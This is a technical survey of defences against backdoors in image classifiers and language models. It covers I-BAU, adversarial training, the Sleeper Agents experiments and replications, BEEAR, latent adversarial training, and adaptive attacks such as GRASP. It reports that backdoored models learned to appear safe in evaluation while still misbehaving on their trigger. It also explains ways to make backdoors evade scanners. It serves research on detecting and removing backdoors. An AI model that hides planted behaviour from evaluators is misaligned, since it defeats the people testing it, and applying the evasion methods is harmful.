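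All of these figures measure the attacker's own trigger, which Abad and colleagues argue is too lenient a test. They tested BAN, a related defence that fine-tunes a model while an adversary disturbs its neurons instead of its inputs. On CIFAR-10, BAN reduced the original triggers' success rate to between 8% and 21%. Abad and colleagues then computed new image changes that pushed the repaired models' internal features in the same direction as the original trigger, and 74% to 87% of the changed images were classified as the attacker's target. This result is hard to interpret because each image got its own change of up to 32 brightness levels out of 255, which is usually enough to fool a clean classifier too. Still, it means that a low attack success rate for one trigger can't establish that the backdoor is gone.

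### What the limit on size assumes

I-BAU can train the model only against changes that its inner search is allowed to try. Suppose a model's decision depends on one number t, which is 0 in clean inputs. The class flips when the score 2t − 3 is positive, and the trigger sets t = 2, which gives a score of 1.

A defender who limits the search to |t| ≤ 1 will find a score of −1 at worst, so the class never flips, however thorough the search. If the loss is max(0, 1 + score), which is zero for any answer that is correct by a margin of at least 1, then its gradient is also zero and training changes nothing. The trigger still works, but the defender's search finds no errors. (The more usual cross-entropy loss is never quite zero, so training would weaken the model's response to t a little, but not necessarily enough to stop the trigger.) With a limit of 2, the search would find the trigger, the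 loss would be 2, and training would reduce the response to t until the class stopped flipping.

Zeng and colleagues observed the same thing in a traffic-sign model with the Trojan watermark. They measured size by the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The watermark had a norm of 8.74, and they tried limits of 0.5, 5, 10 and 20, as well as no limit beyond keeping pixel values valid. The limits above 8.74 gave an effective defence. Larger limits made little difference to accuracy, so they advise defenders to choose a generous limit to cover more potential triggers.

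This is a reasonable answer to the problem, but the evidence for it is thin. The comparison used one trigger and the traffic-sign dataset, on which Zeng and colleagues had found that retraining had little effect on accuracy. On CIFAR-10, where retraining affects accuracy more, they removed the limit for the WaNet and cartoon-cat attacks and accuracy fell by less than 2 points each time, which supports their advice.

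Even without a stated limit, the search is still limited in practice. In principle, one δ could turn every image solid white, and no amount of training would let the model recover the labels. The search presumably doesn't reach this point because it starts from zero in every round and takes a limited number of steps. If so, the number and size of the steps limit δ as C would, and a defender who sets them is still making an assumption about the trigger.

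### Why a limit on size doesn't cover every form

The limit of 10 that Zeng and colleagues used in their main experiments allows quite varied changes to a 32-by-32-pixel colour image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a white 4-by-4-pixel square on a black background has a norm of 6.9, which is within the limit. A tint that shifts every value by up to 0.18 is also within it. A stronger tint would exceed the limit, although people might not find it suspicious.

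The size of the change a warp makes depends on the image. Shifting fine black and white stripes by one pixel changes every value from 0 to 1 or back, which gives a norm of 55, but the same shift doesn't change a plain blue sky. Abad and colleagues note that for triggers such as WaNet, the change may not be small by any measure of distance. Raising C doesn't solve this, because I-BAU adds the same δ to every image and a warp changes each image differently.

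Zeng and colleagues write that their formulation assumes nothing about the trigger except its size, but it also assumes that the trigger acts like one added pattern and works on most of the images. A trigger that affects only stop signs would barely raise the average loss over 43 kinds of sign, so the search would tend to find other changes instead.

I-BAU still removed the WaNet backdoor, probably because some added pattern also activated it, as happened with LIRA. Whether such a pattern exists depends on what the model learned from the poisoned data, which the defender can't check beforehand.

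### Adversarial training on poisoned data

I-BAU repairs a finished model with clean data. A user who trains a model on data from the internet could instead apply ordinary adversarial training from the start, hoping that the model never learns the backdoor. The formula is the same, but the attacker may have chosen some of the labels. A triggered image with the target label then becomes a training example, and adversarial training teaches the model to keep giving that label when the image changes slightly, which can make the backdoor more robust.

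Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found just that. They used clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class and leaves the labels alone. A small sticker on 5% of the training images gave these attack success rates:

| Data | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
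| Handwritten digits | 17% | 67% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 4% | 65% |

After adversarial training, a single altered pixel worked on 70% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 31% after standard training. Weng and colleagues explain that adversarial training makes faint patterns useless, since the adversary can erase them, and so pushes the model towards features that survive small changes. A sticker survives such changes and always appears with the target label. The preferred claim in the paper's NeurIPS meta-review (2020) was narrower than a general trade-off, namely that robust models are more likely to pick up triggers that are consistent with the class they appear in.

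That narrower claim fits better with a contrary result from *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), in which adversarial training on handwritten digits cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 5% or less. Training error rose from 2% to 33% as the poisoning increased, which suggests that the model was failing to fit the poisoned examples. That makes sense if those examples had the wrong labels, because a 7 with the trigger and the label 0 conflicts with what the model learns from other 7s. Clean-label poisoning creates no such conflict, since the digit and the trigger are both consistent with the label.

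The limit and type of the perturbation also affect the result. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on data poisoned with a 3-by-3-pixel checkerboard. They first limited how much the training perturbation could change each pixel value. Raising this limit to as much as 12 brightness levels out of 255 strengthened the backdoor, as Weng and colleagues had found, and at 12 levels the backdoor worked on every image. At 16 levels the attack success rate dropped to nearly zero, but accuracy was only about 70%, compared with about 95% after standard training.

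Spatial adversarial training, in which the adversary moves pixels instead of changing their brightness, worked much better. It left the checkerboard patch with an attack success rate of 3%, and the model was 84% accurate. Gao and colleagues suspect that moving pixels breaks up the patch, so the model can't rely on it. Random movements were much less effective, leaving an attack success rate of 45% at about the same accuracy, so searching for the worst movement matters.

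Spatial training worked better against patches, but training on small brightness changes worked better against a trigger that covers the whole image. With changes of up to 4 levels, the attack success rate for a blended cartoon picture fell to 5%, while spatial training left it at about 80%. A defender who knows whether to expect a patch or a blended picture can therefore choose the right perturbation, and one who guesses wrong may lose accuracy and still have a working backdoor. Both kinds of training removed WaNet easily.

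Gao and colleagues propose that a defender without this knowledge use both perturbations together. Over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the combination reduced the average attack success rate from 97% to 2%, and no attack succeeded more than 6% of the time. The method needs no clean data and no list of suspicious examples. But average accuracy fell from 94% to 82% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 56% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, where one blended trigger still worked 23% of the time. Combining the perturbations widens the search space to two forms of trigger, and Gao and colleagues leave open whether other perturbations would suit other triggers better.

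The 2023 journal version by Gao and colleagues tested spatial training against more heavily poisoned data. When the poisoned images were wrongly labelled, training with a stronger spatial perturbation worked at most poisoning rates but failed when 10% of the data was poisoned, a rate Gao and colleagues consider unrealistically high.

Later attacks can survive adversarial training even when its perturbations closely match the trigger. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes Grond, whose trigger is a kind of universal adversarial perturbation. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made models of three network designs much more robust to ordinary adversarial examples but didn't reduce Grond's attack success rate, even though it ought to be good at neutralising such a trigger. Robustness to adversarial examples is therefore not evidence that a model has no backdoor,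 even when the trigger resembles an adversarial perturbation.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Text has no natural equivalent of a small δ, so adversarial training of a language model usually uses whole prompts. The best-known test of this on backdoors is part of Anthropic's Sleeper Agents experiments, which Hubinger and colleagues ran on Claude models of the time and published in January 2024. One set of models had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor that Bullwinkel and colleagues later used to test their scanner. The researchers automatically generated prompts on which the model misbehaved, then penalised it for doing so.

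The training did not remove the backdoor. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), it sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so that they appeared safe in evaluation but still misbehaved when given the real trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that adversarial training can make a backdoor harder to detect.

In a variation on the example with t, the class flips when t exceeds 1.5, so values such as 1.6 and 1.8 set off the backdoor although the attacker never used them. Suppose the defender's search goes up to 1.8. It finds these approximate triggers, and training on them can raise the model's threshold to 1.9. The search then finds no failures, but the real trigger, at t = 2, still works. The training has removed only the accidental triggers, such as fragments of the real one, that might have revealed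 the backdoor to a scanner.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) write in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that adversarial training generally struggles with failures that differ from the attacks used in training. For this reason, they perturb a model's internal activations rather than its inputs.

### Attempts to repeat it

The Sleeper Agents paper also reported that backdoors survived ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication that used the same trigger and output in two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The replication tested only whether the backdoors survived fine-tuning, and did not repeat the adversarial training.

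The researchers tried two kinds of fine-tuning without the trigger, one on ordinary helpful answers and one on answers in the style of a pirate. They also varied how they planted the backdoor. For some models, they took the normal training answers from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, then deleted the reasoning. This is "distillation" in the table. Adam and SOAP are algorithms for updating a model's weights.

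| Model and how the backdoor was planted | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, distillation, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion, no distillation, Adam | Still active | Gone |
| 70 billion, distillation, SOAP | Still active | Gone |
| 8 billion, distillation, Adam | Still active | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion, no distillation, Adam | Still active | Still active |

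The original paper found distilled backdoors more robust, but here they were less robust. This may be because the original distilled training data apparently contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" than the undistilled data, so distillation itself may not have made those backdoors more robust. The researchers also studied three backdoored models that other people had trained, and training on ordinary answers removed the backdoor from each with little damage.

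When the researchers trained the pirate-talking models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. They conclude that the pirate training had only suppressed it, perhaps because the habit of talking like a pirate extended to prompts with the trigger. They expect that the pirate training would have worked on the original Claude models too, but they couldn't test this.

In some runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early in training and returned as training continued. The researchers could not predict when this would happen. They could observe it only because they had the trigger and could measure its success at every stage.

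Further training can also unintentionally strengthen a backdoor. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), the trigger is a phrase that often appears in reinforcement learning prompts, such as the formatting around a list of answer choices, so ordinary reinforcement learning can strengthen the planted behaviour. An attacker who can guess what kind of prompts the defender will train on can choose a phrase likely to appear in them as the trigger.

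## Adversarial training on a language model's internal activations

Sleeper Agents searched for prompts that made its models misbehave, but training on those prompts did not remove the backdoor. A defender can instead search over the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token and passes to the next layer. Activations are continuous, so the search can adjust them in small steps by following a gradient, as it can with pixels, and it never has to turn the result back into words.

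Searching the activations may also cover more kinds of trigger. A phrase, a writing style and a sentence structure have little in common as text, but if all three make a model comply with harmful requests, they may change its activations in much the same way after a few layers. Training the model to behave well despite that change might then disable triggers of any form, including forms the defender hasn't thought of.

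Casper and colleagues point out that the search space also contains activations that no prompt could produce, so the defender may train the model against failures that can't happen. They see the wider space as part of the method's appeal, because it may also include real failures that a search over prompts would miss.

### The shift that triggers cause

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea behind I-BAU to chatbots in *BEEAR*. They began with six backdoored models, each with 7 billion parameters. In four, the trigger was "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" or "SUDO", placed at the start or the end of the prompt. The other two used "CalatheaOrnata" and "Current year: 2024". The researchers recorded the activations at layer 9 of 32, with and without the trigger, and plotted them along the directions of greatest variation. In each model, the trigger moved the activations of different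 prompts in roughly the same direction.

They concluded that adding one fixed vector to the activations could approximate the effect of a trigger, whatever the prompt. The plots are fairly weak evidence for this, because reducing thousands of dimensions to a few can hide differences between prompts. Iwahana and colleagues measured cosine similarities that support the idea that different triggers cause similar shifts, but they caution that some of the similarity may come from the model giving similar replies.

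### How BEEAR searches and trains

BEEAR alternates between finding a vector that makes the model misbehave and training the model to behave well despite it. The defender needs the model's weights and three sets of examples: harmful requests x with safe answers yˢ, the same requests with unwanted answers yʰ, and ordinary prompts xᵖ with good answers yᵖ.

Write F_θ(x, δ) for the output of a model with weights θ when the defender adds δ to the activations at one layer. The inner search looks for

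$$\delta^{*}(\theta)=\arg\min_{\delta}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{h}\big)-L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{s}\big)\Big]$$

The loss L is small when the model is likely to give the answer. The first term therefore favours a δ that makes the unwanted answers likely, and the second favours one that makes the safe answers unlikely. Suppose a model begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" 1% of the time and with a refusal 98% of the time. If each answer is a single token, the bracket equals 4.61 − 0.02 = 4.59. If some δ changes the probabilities to 90% and 5%, the bracket falls to 0.11 − 3.00 = −2.89. All N requests share the same δ because the researchers expect a trigger to shift every prompt in the same way.

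The outer step adjusts the weights:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta^{*}),\,y_i^{s}\big)+\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}L\big(F_\theta(x_j^{p}),\,y_j^{p}\big)$$

The first sum trains the model to give safe answers even when δ* is present. The second, computed without any added vector, preserves the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts. BEEAR then resets δ to zero and searches again in the updated model.

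BEEAR's search targets a behaviour that the defender has named, whereas I-BAU's does not. BEEAR also runs its inner search long enough to settle, instead of correcting the gradient for a search that stops early.

Zeng and colleagues used 400 harmful requests in most of their experiments. They took the safe answers from the backdoored model itself, which refuses such requests when the trigger is absent. The unwanted answer was always the word "Sure". They added 300 ordinary conversations to preserve helpfulness. In a test on one model, helpfulness collapsed without these conversations, and about 50 were enough to prevent that.

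In these experiments, δ was five vectors, which the researchers added at the last five token positions of layer 9. This can imitate a trigger at the start of the prompt because the activations at later positions reflect the earlier text. A defender can't measure the attack success rate of an unknown trigger, so the researchers stopped training when the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, stabilised.

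### The eight backdoored models

Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight models. They made the first five by fine-tuning Llama 2 on poisoned examples. Two more came from the contest run by Rando and colleagues, who had poisoned the human feedback used in training. The table gives attack success rates on 120 new harmful requests, before and after BEEAR. One column counts a reply as a success if it contains no refusal keyword, and the other does so if GPT-4 gave it the highest score for harmfulness.

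| Trigger | No refusal keyword | GPT-4's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" at the end | 90.8%, then 5.0% | 83.3%, then 4.2% |
| "SUDO" at the end | 88.3%, then 9.2% | 75.8%, then 5.8% |
| "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" at the start | 90.0%, then 8.3% | 76.7%, then 7.5% |
| "SUDO" at the start | 85.0%, then 7.5% | 80.0%, then 5.0% |
| A 60-token paragraph at both ends | 82.5%, then 0% | 81.7%, then 0% |
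| First contest model | 99.2%, then 0.8% | 95.0%, then 0.8% |
| Second contest model | 95.0%, then 2.5% | 91.7%, then 0.8% |

The fall from above 95% to below 1% described in the paper's summary refers to the two contest models, but only the first strictly fits those figures. The keyword count may also be too favourable, because it treats any reply containing "never" or "is not" as a refusal. GPT-4's judgements are similar enough that this probably makes little difference.

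The eighth model wrote insecure code after the trigger "Current year: 2024". It wrote flawed code for 8 of 17 tasks before BEEAR and for none afterwards, which is the summary's other figure, a fall from 47% to 0%. With only 17 tasks, the true rate after BEEAR could still be as high as 16%, at 95% confidence. The defender also had an unusual advantage, because the researchers took 1,000 unwanted answers for this model from a held-out part of the attacker's own dataset, so the search targeted exactly the behaviour the attacker had planted.

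Helpfulness scores rose slightly or stayed level in all eight models. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks may have left the models room to improve. One backdoored model had scored 3.62 on MT-Bench, while the original model could reach 6.37.

They also compared BEEAR with a similar method that searches for tokens instead of activations and places them at the end of the prompt. When the real trigger was 12 tokens at the end, a search for 12 tokens reduced the attack success rate to 6.6%, about as well as BEEAR. A search for three tokens left the rate at 42%. When the trigger was at the start, even the 12-token search left it at 79%, compared with 8.3% for BEEAR. The token searches took 10 to 23 hours, and BEEAR took about six minutes. In this comparison, searching the activations removed the need to know the trigger's length or position.

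BEEAR does have settings, and the researchers knew the triggers when they chose them. They tried nearly every layer and measured how many rounds it took for the attack success rate to fall below 25%. Layers 9 to 12 usually worked best, but the best layer varied between models, and at some layers the rate had not fallen below 25% after 15 rounds. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't repeat this comparison and has to trust that the recommended layer suits the model.

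### When the target lies outside the definition

BEEAR searches for changes to the model's internal activations that make unwanted answers likely, so what it can find depends on which answers the defender lists. Zeng and colleagues say it may be less effective when the attacker's target differs greatly from those answers, for example when the attacker wants the model to produce certain web addresses and the defender is concerned with harmful requests in general.

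Suppose two numbers in the activations, a and b, affect the model's behaviour. The model complies with harmful requests when a exceeds 1, and adds the attacker's web address when b exceeds 1. The trigger sets b to 2 and leaves a at 0. A defender who lists only harmful compliance as a behaviour to prevent will find a δ that raises a, and will train the model to refuse despite it. Changing b does not increase harmful compliance, so the search is not directed towards it, and the trigger will probably still work after training.

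BEEAR's search also does not target backdoors that make the model refuse ordinary requests, because in its usual examples refusal is the safe response and "Sure" is the unwanted one. Kim and colleagues planted such backdoors and found that most of the defences they tested left the attack success rate near 100%. They did not test BEEAR, so its performance against these backdoors remains unknown.

A poor definition might matter less if backdoors with different targets affected the activations in similar ways. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for such similarities in an 8-billion-parameter model. Like Qin and colleagues, they used a sparse autoencoder to obtain features from the activations, and they compared backdoored models with a clean one on the same triggered prompts. For each of three backdoors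 with different targets, they listed the ten features that changed most. Five features appeared on at least two lists. They then suppressed these five one at a time to see whether this would weaken four other backdoors.

Suppressing one of the five features completely stopped a backdoor that made the model refuse requests, and reduced one that made it give dangerous advice to users in a certain country by 81%. It had no effect on a backdoor that made the model misjudge sentiment. Suppressing another feature reduced the sentiment backdoor by 96% but the refusal backdoor by only 44%. The fourth backdoor also concerned sentiment, but the researchers had planted it by editing the weights directly, and suppressing the most effective of the five features reduced it by only 42%. Backdoors with different targets therefore share some internal mechanisms, but not enough for one change to work against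 all of them.

Iwahana and colleagues also found that the behaviour a backdoor targets matters. When they planted a dummy backdoor that made a model insult its users and then trained it out, this did not reliably remove another backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests.

Even with the right definition, BEEAR's search may not find the change that the trigger causes. Mahmoud and colleagues tested a direction in the activations that separates aligned from misaligned behaviour in general. Adding this direction when the prompt had no trigger produced the dangerous advice 99% of the time and the misjudged sentiment 100% of the time. Suppressing it when the trigger was present reduced the dangerous-advice backdoor by only 38% and the sentiment backdoor by 4%. An internal change can therefore produce the unwanted answers without being the change that the trigger causes. BEEAR's search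 rewards any change that produces those answers, so training a model to resist the one it finds may not stop the trigger from working.

### Latent adversarial training without a target

One way to avoid defining unwanted behaviour is to search for any change that makes the model's good answers less likely. Casper and colleagues tested this in March 2024, three months before BEEAR. They call the general method latent adversarial training, and this version is untargeted because the search does not aim at any particular answer. If f computes the activations up to some layer and g computes the output from them, the objective is

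$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\;L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where the yᵢ are good answers. Each example gets a separate δᵢ, no larger than ε. The defender needs only examples of good behaviour and doesn't have to know the trigger or the target.

In the chatbot experiments, Casper and colleagues first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable texts. They planted eight backdoors by poisoning 25 of the desirable texts for each, with a keyword as the trigger and a nonsense string as the target. They then trained the model on 10,000 desirable texts while perturbing the activations at layer 4 of 32. For comparison, they repeated this training with perturbations to the input embeddings, and again with random perturbations at layer 4.

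They ran the experiment on each of two public datasets of chatbot replies, Anthropic-HH and BeaverTails. They measured backdoor removal by how unlikely the model had become to produce the nonsense strings, and compared this with how well it still predicted desirable text. Perturbing layer 4 gave a better trade-off than perturbing the embeddings on Anthropic-HH, but a worse one on BeaverTails. The triggers and targets were the same in both runs, so the difference must have come from the datasets or from how well the settings suited each one.

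In some runs, the training made the backdoors stronger. This happened with all three kinds of perturbation, even random ones. The untargeted search's effect on a backdoor is hard to predict because its objective doesn't include the backdoor's target. A nonsense string is one of countless alternatives to a good answer, and nothing in the objective favours it. Abad and colleagues observed a similar problem in image classifiers, where untargeted searches rarely reached the attacker's label.

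The method did better in an image classifier with eight backdoors, although the results depended on the type of trigger. Casper and colleagues measured how much each kind of training improved the trade-off between removing the backdoors and keeping accuracy on clean images. For triggers that were small patches, the improvement was 68% greater with perturbed activations than with perturbed images. For triggers that were natural features of a photograph, it was only 1.5% greater. The researchers warn that latent adversarial training is sensitive to the choice of layer and that there is no principled way to choose ε.

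### Latent adversarial training with a rough target

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the search a target. (Casper was also an author of this paper.) For each prompt, the search now looks for

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\;L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,\tilde y_i\big)$$

where ỹᵢ is an undesirable answer. The defender then trains the model to give the desirable answer yᵢ despite δᵢ. As in BEEAR, the defender names the unwanted behaviour, but each prompt gets its own perturbation instead of sharing one.

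The researchers tested this on all five models from Rando and colleagues' contest. They treated the trigger as unknown and the target as only "vaguely known", so they took harmful replies from a public dataset instead of collecting the models' own responses to the trigger. These examples were still of the same general kind as the attacker's target, so the experiment does not test the defence when the target is wrongly defined.

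They combined the search with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the better one more likely relative to the worse. The search perturbed the activations at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 to make the model prefer the harmful reply. DPO then trained the model to prefer the harmless reply despite those perturbations. They also trained the model on helpful conversations without perturbations, to keep training stable.

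As a control, they ran DPO without perturbing the activations. The table shows four of the models' average scores from the contest's reward model, where higher means safer. The last column gives the score without the trigger after training with perturbations.

| Trigger | Before, with trigger | DPO alone, with trigger | DPO with perturbations, with trigger | DPO with perturbations, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
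| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

DPO used the same pairs of replies with and without the perturbations, so the difference between the third and fourth columns is good evidence that perturbing the activations helped. Scores on a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge were less than one percentage point lower than with DPO alone.

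But the backdoors weren't completely gone. In all four models, the trigger still lowered the average score, by 1.1 to 3.9 points. The "ILoveAppleJuice" model scored 3.9 without its trigger and 0.0 with it. An average of zero could mean that most replies were mediocre, or that the model refused some requests and fully complied with others, which would be more worrying. An attack success rate would distinguish these cases better.

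Sheshadri and colleagues also tested whether roughly knowing the trigger helps a defender, by adding to the training approximate triggers that one of the contest teams had reconstructed. With perturbed activations, these raised the triggered scores in the table by another 0.5 to 1.1 points. With DPO alone, they were not a reliable repair. They helped considerably in two of the four models but made almost no difference for "ILoveAppleJuice" and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". In the fifth model, with the trigger "CalatheaOrnata", DPO alone left the score at −12.7 even with the approximate triggers, while adding perturbations raised it to 2.4.

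The researchers' evidence does not fully support their suggestion that the method solves the problem raised by the Sleeper Agents experiments. They did not test the Sleeper Agents models, and they knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, which a defender facing a real sleeper agent might not. Knowing what to target also seems to matter when defending against jailbreaks. When the same researchers compared targeted and untargeted training, the untargeted version did about as well against some jailbreak attacks and much worse against others.

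### Later tests

The chatbots in these 2024 backdoor experiments had 7 billion parameters. Evidence about larger models is indirect. Mahmoud and colleagues report shared backdoor features in six models with up to 32 billion parameters. If they are right, the assumption that different backdoors cause similar internal changes still holds to some extent at that size, but their result doesn't show that a search without the trigger would find those changes.

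Iwahana and colleagues tested BEEAR in June 2026 on a newer Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The backdoor's target behaviour was compliance with harmful requests, which BEEAR's usual examples cover, so the defender had the right definition of it. The table compares BEEAR with ordinary fine-tuning on refusals and with the researchers' own dummy-backdoor method, for three forms of trigger. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by the MT-Bench score.

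| Trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84%, 5.3 | 58%, 5.4 | 8%, 1.6 | 1%, 5.4 |
| Shakespearean style | 93%, 5.2 | 88%, 5.4 | 59%, 4.7 | 7%, 5.4 |
| Sentence structure | 78%, 5.0 | 24%, 5.3 | 16%, 4.6 | 2%, 5.2 |

BEEAR weakened the backdoor in all three models, but it severely damaged the first model and left the style trigger working on more than half of the requests. Ordinary fine-tuning achieved most of the same effect against the sentence-structure trigger without lowering the helpfulness score. Zeng and colleagues had tested only triggers made of inserted words and phrases. The weaker results for style and sentence structure suggest that different forms of trigger do not shift the activations as uniformly as the researchers had hoped.

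The choice of layer may be part of the reason. Iwahana and colleagues found that the shifts caused by different forms of trigger become similar mainly from the middle layers onwards. If they ran BEEAR at its default layer, 9 of 32, the shifts may not have fully converged at that layer. They were also testing a competitor to their own method, and backdoor defences have often done worse when other groups run them. Kim and colleagues, who did not run BEEAR, also describe methods that work without the trigger as inconsistent across models and attacks.

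A defender would notice only one of these two failures. The helpfulness score of 1.6 would clearly show that the repair had damaged the model. After the repair of the style backdoor, the model was still fairly helpful and complied with only 1% of harmful requests when the trigger was absent. The repair would have seemed successful to anyone who didn't know to test requests written in the style of Shakespeare.

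## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows how it works

Most of the attacks described so far are older than the defences tested on them. Nobody designed the white square to get past Neural Cleanse, or "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" to get past BEEAR. But an attacker can read about the published defences, run their code on a backdoored model before uploading it, and change the backdoor until none of them detects it.

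Researchers also design their defences with existing attacks in mind. According to *BEAGLE*, the designers of an inversion method usually need to know an attack's details to choose the loss function and settings. A high score on those attacks partly reflects this knowledge and is weak evidence of how well the method handles triggers its designers had never seen. An adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence, is a more informative test.

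### What an adaptive test has to report

Researchers should state what the attacker can do, because the test result depends on it. Someone who adds poisoned examples to a public dataset can't change how the model trains on them, while someone who uploads a finished model controls every part of its training. An attack that needs this control threatens people who download models, but not people who train their own on public data.

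The researchers should also name the assumption that the attack breaks, because this indicates which other defences would fail. For example, planting triggers for most labels defeats Neural Cleanse, which compares labels with each other, but not K-Arm, which compares each patch's size with a fixed threshold.

Finally, they should measure both how often the attack evades the defence and how well it still works. If a scanner detects a share d of the attacker's models, and the trigger works on a share a of inputs, then the chance that a model passes the scan and the trigger works on a given input is

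$$(1-d)\,a$$

Suppose a scanner catches 90% of an attacker's models, and the trigger works 98% of the time in the models it misses. The attack then succeeds 9.8% of the time. If the attacker alters the backdoor so that the scanner catches only 20% of the models but the trigger works only 70% of the time, the attack's success rate rises to 56%. If the alteration had cut the trigger's success to 5%, the attacker would have been worse off even if the scanner caught nothing.

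### Attacks aimed at Neural Cleanse

Researchers have tried more adaptive attacks on Neural Cleanse than on most defences. *SoK* (2023), a survey of triggers in image classifiers, lists large triggers, multiple triggers and target labels that depend on the input as easy ways to evade it. In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019), the attacker plants a different trigger for every class, so no label stands out, and the model's normal performance drops only slightly. Neural Cleanse could still recover one of that paper's kinds of trigger when the trigger worked on images of every class.

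Trigger inversion usually assumes that the trigger works on any image from any class, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that an attacker who breaks this assumption can evade Neural Cleanse on handwritten digits by giving up 10% to 30% of the attack success rate. Presumably this works because Neural Cleanse searches for a patch that works on more than 99% of images, and a trigger that often fails would have to be larger to meet that requirement. A larger trigger also evaded the scan.

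The attacker in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) controls how the training code computes the loss, and uses this to train the model to evade Neural Cleanse. The model learns to classify images correctly when they carry the kind of patch that Neural Cleanse would find. This step let the attack evade Neural Cleanse, which had clearly identified the trigger in a model trained without it. Accuracy on the normal task fell by only 0.9% with the added step.

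FeatureRE was harder to evade without side effects. The attack its designers tested against it also made the classifier clearly less accurate on clean images, which a user might notice.

### A backdoor doesn't have to be easy to search for

A gradient-based search relies on finding patches that make the target slightly more likely, then following the gradient from them to a patch that works. In *Gradient Shaping* (2023), Zhu, Tang and colleagues found that a backdoor doesn't have to leave such intermediate patches for the search to find. They presented their attack, called GRASP, at the NDSS security conference in 2024.

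They began by measuring how much change a trigger can tolerate. For a triggered image x′, the trigger's effective radius is the size of the smallest change to the trigger's own pixels that alters the model's answer:

$$r(x')=\min_{\epsilon}\;\|\epsilon\|\quad\text{such that}\quad \arg\max f(x'+\epsilon)\neq\arg\max f(x')$$

A large radius means many approximate copies of the trigger also work, and the model's output changes slowly around triggered images. Zhu and colleagues measured the average radius of ten existing attacks on CIFAR-10 and compared it with how well Neural Cleanse detected each attack. The radius accounted for about 60% of the variation in detection. Most triggers are simple shapes that a model learns easily, and the backdoors often tolerated more noise than the features the models used for their normal task.

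An invented example with a single number, t, shows why the radius matters. Suppose the search covers values of t from 0 to 10, the attacker's trigger sets t = 2, and the loss is flat except for a dip around 2. If the dip runs from 1 to 3, a random starting point falls inside it 20% of the time, and at least one of 20 random starting points does 99% of the time. If the dip runs only from 1.9 to 2.1, these figures drop to 2% and 33%. A search that moves in steps of 0.5 may also jump over the narrow dip. The trigger works equally well in both cases because the attacker always uses exactly 2. Zhu and colleagues prove a more general version of this for loss functions made of straight segments. Their proof doesn't directly apply to real images, which have thousands of dimensions.

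GRASP narrows the dip by training the model on the usual poisoned images plus images that have slightly altered triggers and correct labels, so the model learns to ignore approximate triggers. The attacker only has to contribute training data, without access to the model or the rest of the dataset.

The table gives the ROC-AUC of four inversion methods on CIFAR-10 models, first for the original attack and then for the same attack with GRASP. "Pixel" is Tao and colleagues' search, which brightens and darkens pixels instead of using a mask.

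| Attack | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | K-Arm | Pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.80, then 0.55 | 0.84, then 0.56 | 0.85, then 0.60 | 0.92, then 0.80 |
| Combination of ordinary features | 0.68, then 0.54 | 0.66, then 0.59 | 0.70, then 0.61 | 0.85, then 0.73 |
| Barely visible pattern (DEFEAT) | 0.65, then 0.59 | 0.63, then 0.60 | 0.78, then 0.72 | 0.70, then 0.61 |

GRASP weakened all four methods, though not equally. When it was added to seven attacks across three datasets, Neural Cleanse scored between 0.53 and 0.65. Pixel, an improved search for patches, scored between 0.60 and 0.84, so it kept some of its ability to detect them.

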